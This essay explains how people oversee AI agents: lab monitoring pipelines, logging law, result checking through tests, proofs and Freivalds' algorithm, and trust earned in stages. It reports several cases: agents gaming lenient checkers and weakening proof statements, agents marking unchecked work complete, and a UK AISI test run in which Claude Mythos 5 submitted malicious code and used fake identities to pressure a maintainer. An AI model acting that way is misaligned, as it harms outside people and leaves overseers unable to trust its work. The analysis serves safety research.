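The shop's developer can read one night's log, but a large AI company has too many transcripts to read them all, so it uses a monitor, usually another AI model, to flag suspicious ones. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the typical arrangement at an AI lab. The monitor reads each agent's actions and reasoning. A second stage filters, sorts and summarises what the monitor flagged. A small team of people then reviews tens of cases a week and can escalate the serious ones.

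In March 2026, OpenAI described its own system in unusual detail in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. Tarre's article on the system reports that the monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, and had access to the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and the results of its tool calls. The system covered over 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from unusual or local set-ups. The monitor reviewed each run within 30 minutes of its end, assigned a category and a severity, and alerted people to the cases that needed investigation.

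In five months the monitor covered tens of millions of runs. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the monitor. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, plus others that people would probably have missed.

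This is good evidence that reviewing records at scale is possible and finds real faults. It is weaker evidence that serious misbehaviour is rare, because OpenAI acknowledged that it could not confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on ordinary work. Controlled studies of AI reviewers can measure miss rates, but only for faults that researchers planted.

The 30 minutes also start only when the session ends. If the shop's agent starts an eight-hour run at ten and begins paying the wrong customers at eleven, it can do so for seven hours before the review begins. OpenAI wants to shorten the delay and perhaps eventually check actions before they happen. Some of its monitoring is already faster. In an incident that Rein links to, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes of it reaching an outside chatbot, and a person started reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI took another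 two and a half hours to stop the run, so most of the delay came after detection.

People read only a tiny fraction of what is recorded. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, calculate from OpenAI's figures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding runs were escalated for review. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, after software has filtered the flags and an AI model has summarised them. That may be enough if the filters are good at picking out the worst cases.

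### Why outsiders cannot judge these systems

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, found in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published anything about after-the-fact monitoring, and that neither had published enough for an outsider to assess it. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the flagged ones reach a person. OpenAI's claim that its monitor caught everything employees had reported is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

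The gap matters because losses compound at each stage. In an invented example, a monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filter passes on half of those, and human reviewers recognise 80% of what they see. The reviewers then recognise 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% of the attacks. A company that published only the 90% figure would make its oversight look much better than it is.

GovAI recommends that companies:

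- report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of use;
- report the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review;
- report the share of those that the reviewers then escalate;
- report the time between an attack and its detection;
- make the synthetic attacks resemble the attacks that a real misaligned model might attempt.

The last one is the hardest, since nobody has a collection of real attacks to copy. If the synthetic attacks are too easy, the second and third figures will look good but mean very little.

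Published coverage figures can also mislead. According to Claims Journal, METR looked in October at OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, and estimated that the monitoring could apply to only about 75% to 94% of their traffic. This is consistent with the 99.9% figure from March, which was for standard coding work, but someone who knew only the March figure would overestimate the monitoring's coverage of OpenAI's agents. Publishing separate figures for each type of use, as GovAI requests, would prevent this.

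METR has also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that covers misaligned models (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so the reviewers did not test the monitoring itself.

The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Still, the people who saw more of the evidence ended up less confident, which supports GovAI's complaint about the published figures.

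*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside a company, where they could check which flags reach reviewers, how quickly, and whether anyone acts in time to prevent harm. A METR pilot has already addressed most questions about the monitors' coverage and accuracy, but it left escalation and human review for later assessments. Checking the company's own logs would take even longer and could use a lot of computing power.

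### Logging duties in law

The European Union's AI Act requires some records for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on the organisation that uses the system. An agent that repairs a shop's payment code would probably not count as high-risk.

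These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU has since amended the Act, so the later dates probably apply.

Six months is a short time to keep records that people may need to search again. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and a company that deleted its transcripts after the six-month legal minimum could have destroyed the evidence by then. Article 12 also doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident, although Bengio and colleagues see regulators and standards bodies converging on tamper-evident logs as part of a common baseline.

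The Singapore principle is voluntary, but it goes further by covering agents of all kinds and calling for an interface where users can inspect what an agent did for them. Bengio and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI proposal for an "action ledger", which would let users audit an agent without approving every step. At the shop, the ledger could list each refund on one line, with the customer, the amount and the original charge, and the developer could read it each morning instead of waiting until Friday.

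## The case for checking the result, whoever produced it

A developer who reads that ledger can decide whether a refund was right without knowing why the agent sent it. They only need to check whether the bank's list shows two identical charges for the order or just one.

Some people would rely on checks like this for nearly everything an agent hands back. They argue that nobody has to trust whoever produced a result if someone can check it soundly and with much less work than it took to produce. A sound check never accepts a wrong result, or does so only with a known and tiny probability. The result would have to pass the same check whether the agent made a mistake, followed an attacker's planted instructions or set out to deceive. The developer also wouldn't have to follow the agent's reasoning, which matters more as agents take on work that few people understand.

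The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, applies the argument to software. If AI models must supply proofs that their code is correct, and a reliable program checks those proofs, it "doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the models try again. Kleppmann would prefer such code to handwritten code. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library, is an extreme example of this approach. Language models wrote all of it in assembly, a low-level language that people find hard to review. Its developers rely on proofs that each routine computes the right algorithm and does not leak secrets through its running time.

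Few results come with a check that strong. From roughly weakest to strongest, the developer can read the work, test it, run it again from scratch, use evidence that comes with the result, or ask for a proof that a computer can check. A check is stronger the less it depends on the checker's skill or luck. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks evidence in a similar way, with formal proof at the top, tests and physical measurements below it, and human judgement and the opinions of AI models near the bottom. A stronger check isn't necessarily more useful, since a reader may notice any kind of fault, while a proof covers only what somebody thought to state.

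### Reading, testing and running it again

Reading a result catches only the faults that are visible in it. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which an agent analysed the water balance of large river basins. The agent left out the weighting for how much of each area is land, but no error message appeared. The chart looked professional, and its numbers were so close to the correct ones that a reader would not have spotted the problem by eye.

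The same experiment suggests a way to reduce the amount of reading needed. When the models could use only a catalogue of validated tools, the share of tasks they got right on the first attempt rose from about 5% to 82%. The experiment covered only seven tasks, all in hydrology, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other work.

A test runs the work on chosen cases and compares what happens with what should happen. At the shop, a test might place one order and confirm that the program sends one charge. Testing is stronger than reading the code because the code has to work, at least in that case. Its weakness is that it covers only the chosen cases. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 585,000 years. If double charges happen only when the bank's reply is late, every test with a prompt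 reply will pass.

Rerunning the work from the raw data on a clean machine exposes figures that the agent made up and results that depended on a file left over from an earlier attempt. If the work involves random numbers, an exact repeat also needs the seeds, the starting values from which the computer generated them. But the same code repeats the same mistakes, so the river figure would come out wrong again. A separately written analysis is more likely to produce a different answer when the first is wrong, though it takes about as much work as the first and can contain the same errors.

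### Results that carry their own evidence

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. The shop's agent could attach to each refund the bank's reference numbers for both charges, and the developer could look them up in seconds. That would confirm the refunds on the list, but it wouldn't reveal a customer the agent had missed.

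The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a striking check of this kind in the 1970s. It applies to multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose an agent receives two matrices *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, and returns a matrix *C* that it claims is their product. The checker does the following:

1. Toss a fair coin *n* times to make a column *r* of zeros and ones.
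2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result, to get *A*(*Br*).
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Reject *C* if the two answers differ.

A correct *C* always passes, because *A*(*Br*) equals (*AB*)*r*. A wrong *C* may also pass, but not every time. For example, suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent returns 51 instead of 50.

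If the coins give *r* = (1, 1), then *Br* is (11, 15) and *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93), but *Cr* is (41, 94), so the check catches the error. If the coins give (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the check misses the error, because the zero cancels the column of *C* that contains it. Two of the four possible values of *r* expose the error.

For matrices of any size, a round misses a wrong answer at most half the time. Let *D* be *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has an entry *d* that isn't zero, in some column *j*. *C* passes only if *Dr* is zero in every row, including the row that contains *d*. In that row, *Dr* equals *d* × *r*ⱼ plus terms that do not involve *r*ⱼ. If the coin for *r*ⱼ is tossed last, those other terms are already fixed, so heads and tails give totals that differ by *d*, and at most one can be zero.

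Each new round uses fresh coins, so the chance that a wrong answer survives 20 rounds is at most

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million.

The check also takes much less computation than redoing the multiplication. With 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, multiplying a matrix by a column takes a million small multiplications. Each round does this three times, so 20 rounds take 60 million. Multiplying *A* by *B* again in the ordinary way takes a billion, about 17 times as many as the check. With 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, it takes about 167 times as many. Faster ways of multiplying large matrices reduce the check's advantage but do not eliminate it.

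The guarantee holds for any wrong answer, including one the agent designed to fool the checker, as long as the agent cannot predict the coin tosses. If it knew all 20 columns beforehand, it could construct a wrong matrix that passed every round. The arithmetic also has to be exact. Computers usually round decimals, and a checker that allows for small rounding differences will also miss errors of that size.

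Engineers have built something similar for whole programs. Some systems run a program and return a short mathematical proof that it ran as written on the given input, so the recipient doesn't have to rerun it. Such a proof would not have revealed the error in the river figure, because the agent's script did run as written.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A machine-checked proof can cover every case. Its author writes it in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq, in which each step must follow from definitions, a few accepted axioms or earlier steps. A small program called the kernel checks every step. The sign error that undermined one of OpenAI's October arguments would have made a formal proof fail at the line where it occurred.

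Mathematicians already accept AI-written work on the basis of checking the result. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote a complete formal proof in 11 days, largely by itself. It contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, so nobody is likely to read it through. But people do need to know that the computer checked the right theorem. Anthropic therefore used another program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library, and it reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

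In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude produced a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that more than 175,000 modules of the proof passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers, the second of which guards against a bug in the first.

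Programmers use the same method to show that code meets a specification, the exact statement of what a correct result must satisfy. This used to be extremely slow, and experts took about 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system kernel of roughly 8,700 lines. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs, including some that had gone unnoticed for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the length of the proofs at a billion lines.

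The guarantees are impressive but limited. For example, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, whereas ordinary testing would try only a sample of those inputs. The proofs don't cover longer inputs, multithreaded applications, or applications that call the library in ways the test programs don't. They also don't cover the kinds of chip used in most laptops and servers. Even without memory errors, the library could still return wrong answers.

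Claude proved these properties for the compiled code, the instructions that the chip runs, so a compiler bug cannot undermine the result. Others have since proved properties of compiled code for more common chips. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the whole run of a Linux program on x86, the family of chips in most PCs. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

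*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, as compiled for the ARM chips found in most phones. These properties concern the secrecy of messages as well as the behaviour of the code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of checked proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and chip description that people have to trust, or about one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. People therefore have much less to read than the full proof, although 26,000 lines is still a lot to read carefully.

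### A true theorem about the wrong thing

The kernel does not check whether the specification is what anyone wanted. Suppose the shop's developer asks for a proof that no customer ever pays the same amount twice within an hour. A program proven to meet that specification could not sell a customer a second coffee at the same price within the hour. Specifying instead that no order is ever charged twice avoids that problem, but a program that never charges anyone would also meet that specification.

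*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a deliberately false step from a test set called FaithformBench: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the power multiplies the result by 9. An AI model translated the step into Lean and declared *x* to be a natural number (a non-negative whole number). No such power of 3 equals 5, so the assumption can never hold. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

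This problem seems to be common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent's Lean versions of graduate-level statements were valid Lean 89.5% of the time but faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. Rewarding an agent for finishing proofs also gives it an incentive to weaken statements until it can prove them. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that specifications need experts, but the examples support that claim.

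The proof may also concern the wrong program. If Claude reads the payment code and writes its own Lean version, it might drop the branch that handles late replies, and a proof about the Lean version would miss the double charges. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the appendix of the paper that introduced the general method. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Such descriptions from leading models scored near 100% on grammar and about 46% on agreement with the real code.

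Working directly on compiled code avoids this translation, although the proof then depends on an accurate description of the chip. When a separate model of the program is necessary, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, which catches some mistakes with little effort. Either way, a person should read the specification, even if nobody reads the proof. The shop's specification might be three lines long, and a shopkeeper could spot the problem with the second coffee.

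### Code that passes its tests and still gets turned down

A set of tests is also a specification, and usually a partial one. METR measured how partial such tests are in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, agents try to fix real problems reported in open-source projects, and automated tests decide whether they succeeded. METR wanted to know whether the projects' maintainers would accept the fixes that passed.

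For the study, four active maintainers from three projects were hired to review 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 reported problems. Of the AI changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted. Without being told which changes came from AI, they decided whether to accept each one or ask for more work, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

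The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although the project had accepted all of them before. METR treated 68% as the highest rate any author could expect and divided the AI acceptance rates by it, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when the tests did, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

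Some rejected changes did not fix the reported problem or broke something else in the project. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. The difference matters to someone who has already installed the code. If a fix for double charges breaks refunds, the shop loses money right away, while a clumsy fix that works may take up some of the shop's time next year.

The figure of one half probably overstates the trouble with current agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several generations have followed it. The agents also had one attempt with no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. The reviewing was somewhat artificial too, because the problems were old and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks.

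A later benchmark suggests that the gap had not closed by June 2026. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the company Cognition built a benchmark to measure whether maintainers would accept a change, and that Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the hardest subset, 13.4%. Cognition chose those tasks for their difficulty, so the score isn't comparable with METR's. Like METR's, it predates the current models.

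### When the checker is the weak point

The software around a proof can contain bugs that the proof doesn't cover. Ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a program that compresses files. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. (A program that left the data alone in both directions would satisfy this as well, but lean-zip has other proofs about the compression itself.)

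In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes set a Claude agent to look for flaws in lean-zip, after removing the theorems and documentation that would reveal the code was verified. Over 105 million automated trials with generated inputs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find one in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run. They also found a way to crash the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. The result is encouraging for proof as a method, and a good reason to ask exactly which parts of a program a proof covers.

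An outside review can show what a system's developers proved and what they assumed. A review published by the Ethereum Foundation did this for claims about SP1, a system that proves a program ran as written, by going through the Lean code. The developers had assumed, among other things, that Lean's kernel and their own translation of the official RISC-V specification were correct. They had also made less usual assumptions about the computer's memory and some lookup tables. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so anyone who buys "verified" software should ask for the list of axioms first.

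Agents can also exploit a weak checker, as the ones in Ganesan's experiments did with a lenient scoring program. They can do this unintentionally if they are allowed to keep trying. Suppose a set of tests accepts 1% of wrong answers. An agent that submits 100 different wrong answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). With 20 rounds of Freivalds' check on each answer, using new random choices each time, that chance is below one in 10,000. Kleppmann's cycle of rejection and retry is safe with a sound checker, but with an imperfect one it becomes a search for the checker's mistakes. The shop's developer could let the agent retry against one set of tests and keep another set for a single final check.

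Even a check that is sound covers only the output, so someone who relies on checking results still needs a sandbox or a record for everything else the agent could access.

### How much work gets checked at all

Agents often stop without making even a weak check. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 work sessions with a coding agent on one developer's computer at Intel between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human request to the next, and found 893 in which the agent changed code. In an estimated 23.4% of these, the agent made no check after its last change (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%).

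The agents' to-do lists looked worse. Of 322 items that an agent marked complete after editing files, 57.8% had no check between the edit and the mark. A manager who read only the list would have counted all 322 as done.

Khan and K S began with a program that put the unchecked share at 42.1%, largely because it missed informal checks. After several corrections it gave 25.1%, and they adjusted that figure for the program's remaining mistakes to get their final estimate. Of the checks that agents did make, only 4.5% were formal tests, while 40.3% were runs of the changed program and 20.5% were looks at the result in a browser.

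These figures come from one person's work, and an unchecked change may still be good. But the agent's own trial runs counted as checks, so the share of episodes checked by someone or something other than the agent would presumably be much smaller.

Independent checks are especially scarce in AI-run research. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems, mostly in computing, that carry out at least one stage of research autonomously. The developers of 83% had released their code, but the developers of only 38% had released the seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. Nine of the systems could complete the whole research cycle without a person. Seven of these checked their work only by mechanically rerunning it, and the developers of another claimed a real check that no outsider had confirmed. The only one with an externally validated check was built before language-model agents and relied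 on physical measurement.

The sample is small and limited to public systems, but the pattern makes sense. AI has produced its most trustworthy discoveries where an automatic check was available, and Ding and colleagues give the example of FunSearch, which made advances in mathematics by keeping only the programs that scored well when a computer ran them. No program can score whether a research question was worth asking. Whether a finding is new is a little easier to check, since someone can search the earlier literature, but only 38% of the systems came with any reported method for doing so. (Two people coding the systems agreed less often about this than about what the developers had released, so the figure is approximate.)

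## The case for giving an agent more freedom in stages

If the shop's agent now makes 20 changes a week and the developer needs half an hour to check each one, checking takes ten hours a week, and twice that if the agent's output doubles. Supporters of staged trust conclude that nobody can keep checking everything forever. Checking every change equally carefully is also wasteful, because time spent on the agent's two-hundredth correction to the wording of a receipt would be better spent on its first change to the refund code.

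They would let the agent earn freedom in each kind of work by building up a record of good results, and take that freedom away after a failure. The developer's early checks would then catch faults and also measure how often the agent produces them. At the shop, there could be three stages:

1. The agent only makes suggestions, and the developer decides what to change and changes it.
2. The agent prepares a complete change, which goes live once the developer approves it.
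3. The agent releases small changes itself, and the developer reviews them later in the week.

The agent can be at stage 3 for receipts and stage 1 for refunds. The hard part is deciding how much good work the agent should do before each promotion. Two older systems offer some guidance.

### Results from strangers' computers

In volunteer computing, a research project splits a huge calculation into small jobs and sends them to computers that members of the public have lent it. The project doesn't know the owners. Some machines are faulty, and some owners return made-up results. The project can't redo all the work itself because it lacks the computing power, which is why it asked for volunteers.

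*Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* (Sarmenta, 2001) compares two defences. In voting, several machines do the same job, and the project accepts an answer when enough of them agree on it. Errors fall exponentially as the number of copies grows, but all the work is done at least twice, and voting works badly when there are many saboteurs. In spot-checking, the project occasionally hands out a job whose answer it already knows. This adds only a fraction to the work, but errors fall more slowly than with voting.

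A short calculation shows why spot checks work at all. Suppose a saboteur falsifies a share *s* of its results and cannot tell which jobs are checks. It passes *k* checks with probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ. A greedy saboteur soon fails one, while a cautious one lasts longer but does less damage. The damage, *s*(1 − *s*)ᵏ, is greatest when *s* = 1/(*k* + 1), and for 20 checks that maximum is about 0.018. If one machine in ten is a saboteur and the project drops every machine that fails a check, the share of wrong results from the machines that pass all 20 is at most about

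(0.1 / 0.9) × 0.018 = 0.002,

or 0.2%. After 40 checks it is about 0.1%, so doubling the checks halves the errors.

Sarmenta then combined the two methods into one called credibility-based fault tolerance. The project estimates the probability that each result is right, and has other machines repeat a job only when that probability is too low. For example, a project that tolerates one error in 10,000 would not accept a single result from a machine with a 0.2% error rate. It could accept matching results from two such machines, because if they err independently, both are wrong in only about four cases in a million. Sarmenta studied these methods in simulations run on a volunteer system called Bayanihan.

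BOINC, the software behind many volunteer projects, has a similar feature called adaptive replication. According to its documentation page *Job replication*, BOINC decides at random whether to duplicate a job, with odds that depend on the measured error rate of the machine that received it. A machine with a low error rate will usually do its job alone, but it cannot predict which of its results another machine will repeat.

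BOINC's method of comparing answers carries over badly to agents. In physical simulations, different types of computer can return slightly different results even when they run the job correctly, so BOINC can restrict the copies of a job to machines that would return identical results. But two agents that fix the same payment fault will almost never write the same code, so the shop would have to run both fixes on the same orders and compare the charges.

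The spot checks also depend on the volunteer not recognising them. A saboteur that can recognise them will answer those jobs honestly, falsify the rest and keep a perfect record. Test jobs are hard to disguise as ordinary ones, even when the jobs are plain calculations.

### Batches from a factory

Factories and their customers have long adjusted inspection to past results. A buyer who receives goods in batches usually can't test every item. The international standard ISO 2859-1 sets out how many to inspect and how many faulty ones to tolerate. For a batch of 1,000 with a quality limit of 1% faulty, the normal plan is to inspect 80 items and accept the batch if no more than two are faulty. Under tightened inspection, the buyer tolerates only one. A supplier whose goods are 3% faulty would get about 57% of its batches through normal inspection and 31% through tightened inspection.

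Under the standard, the buyer tightens inspection after rejecting two of five or fewer consecutive batches, and returns to normal inspection after accepting five in a row. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting deliveries until the supplier improves its process.

Reduced inspection, with a sample of 32 instead of 80, is much harder to earn. In this example the supplier needs at least ten good batches in a row that would also have passed a slightly stricter limit. Production must also be steady, and whoever is responsible for the inspection must agree to it. A single rejected batch or irregular production ends the reduced inspection.

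A supplier loses trust faster than it gains it, and a good record isn't enough if the process that produced it has changed. An agent's user could copy both rules. The rule for stopping deliveries is also worth copying, because an agent that keeps failing at one kind of work should probably stop doing it, however closely its work is checked.

### What a clean record can support

Suppose the agent completes *n* jobs, and the developer checks all of them fully and finds no failures. If the jobs are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any failure rate that would make the record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible is given by

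(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms, *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After an agent completes 300 jobs without a failure, the developer can conclude that its failure rate is below about 1%. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% would have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing this.

A record of 300 jobs without a failure supports the claim that an agent fails on under 1% of jobs, but nothing stronger. An agent that fails one job in 200 would still get through 300 jobs without a failure about 22% of the time. Supporting a claim of under 0.1% takes 3,000 jobs without a failure. At 20 jobs a week, an agent would need 15 weeks to support the 1% claim and nearly three years to support the 0.1% claim.

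The bound also assumes that the developer notices every failure. If the developer's checks miss half of the failures, 300 jobs with no detected failure support only a bound of 2% on the failure rate. A quick skim of each summary might miss nearly all failures, and the record would then be almost no evidence that the rate is low.

One failure weakens the agent's record but doesn't erase it. With one failure in *n* jobs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. One failure in 300 jobs therefore supports "under 1.6%", and supporting "under 1%" would take about 470 jobs in total with no second failure. Restarting the count after each failure and promoting the agent whenever it reaches 300 would be a mistake, because an agent that fails 1% of its jobs would eventually complete 300 in a row by luck, after about 1,900 jobs on average.

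The jobs also have to be independent. If one bug charged 300 customers twice and the agent refunded them all with the same script, the refunds count as something closer to one job than to 300.

When failures must be very rare, nobody can watch a program for long enough to confirm that they are. Some aircraft systems, for example, are supposed to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), the software researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if someone begins with no strong opinion about a program's failure rate, a long period without failure gives only about even odds of another equally long one.

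Suppose the shop wants to know that its agent will destroy the customer records in fewer than one job in 100,000. The agent would have to complete 300,000 jobs without destroying them, which would take 82 years at ten jobs a day. The shop could never collect a long enough track record to justify giving the agent the power to delete the customer records, so the developer has to prevent the deletion some other way.

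### Rules for the shop

These calculations can be turned into rules. The numbers below are illustrative, and the right ones depend on what a failure would cost.

| Kind of action | What the agent needs before it can release first and face review later | What sends it back to needing approval |
|---|---|---|
| Wording on receipts and web pages | 60 approved changes with no fault (supports "under 5%") | Two faults in 20 changes |
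| Refunds under £50 where the bank's list shows two charges for one order | 300 approved refunds, from many separate faults, with no mistake ("under 1%") | One wrong refund |
| Small changes to the payment code | 300 approved changes with no fault, and a tested way to restore the old code | One fault that affects a customer |
| Large refunds, deleting records, changing the agent's own access | No record is enough | The agent never has this freedom |

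Moving from suggestions to prepared changes can take less evidence, perhaps 20 good suggestions, because the developer still approves each change before it takes effect. (This works only if there are few enough changes to read carefully.)

How far the developer demotes an agent should also depend on why it failed. A mistake with a refund is evidence about how the agent handles refunds. But if the agent used a password that nobody gave it, or altered a test to hide a fault, the developer should limit it to making suggestions on all tasks, because that behaviour could appear in any kind of work.

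Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes a formal version of staged freedom for agents that spend money. An agent is tested on whether it obeys constraints, resists false information, and behaves well under pressure. Its lowest result sets its tier, so being good at spotting lies can't make up for ignoring instructions. Each tier limits how much money the agent can commit, and an agent that fails a spot audit is demoted at once. An agent can delegate a job only to another agent that has independently qualified for the job's tier. Without this rule, the shop's trusted agent could hand refunds to an untested helper.

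A developer can demote an agent only after a check finds its mistakes. If the agent sends 20 refunds a day of up to £50 each and the developer reviews them on Fridays, it could send up to £5,000 in wrong refunds over five days before anyone demotes it. A daily review would reduce that maximum to £1,000. The developer should therefore set the size of each stage by how much the shop can afford to lose between reviews. Every stage still needs a limit on damage, so staged trust overlaps with confinement.

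### When the agent or the work changes

The 3/*n* bound applies to future jobs only if they come from the same source as the past ones, which is often not true for an agent. Its developer may replace the model, and the user may give it harder work because it did well on the easy work. If the agent's first 300 changes were to receipt wording, they provide almost no evidence about its ability to redesign the payment system.

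The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, relied too long on an old judgement of this kind. Its *Incident Report* describes a security challenge it ran on simulated networks in July 2026, with 122 runs across seven models. UK AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

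UK AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their sandbox. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier generations of models, which were the ones with the good record, and by its own account it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

A probation period for the new model might have caught the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). At that rate, and with equally difficult tasks, ten closely watched runs would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one with unauthorised actions, and 20 runs about a 99% chance. Some of the July tasks were misconfigured so that they seemed impossible within the rules. This may have encouraged the behaviour, although it also occurred in runs without that fault.

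Baxi's design cancels an agent's certificate whenever its model changes. It would make sense for the shop to do the same when the harness or tools change. But developers replace models often, and an agent that needs 15 weeks to earn promotion may have a new model before then. A practical compromise is to move the agent back one stage after each update and let it return after a shorter run of difficult jobs. The shorter run is enough to catch a common fault like the one in July, but not to support the "under 1%" claim again.

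Baxi also reduces an agent's scores as its certificate ages, using exponential decay. This decay is fastest at first and then slows, though Baxi describes it the other way round. If a score halves in 90 days, it loses about 21% of its original value in the first 30 days and only 13% in the last 30. Someone who wants recent certificates to hold their value needs a different curve or an expiry date.

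### Clean records in tests

Replacing a model would matter less if its user could test the new one thoroughly before giving it any freedom. UK AISI's work on the July incident raises doubts about how much such tests can establish. In October, its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) described an attempt to find out why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. A longer report gives the details.

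Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, took the agent's summary of its work from shortly before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then had each model continue from the edited summary 225 times, while another AI model invented the results of its tool calls so that nothing could reach the internet.

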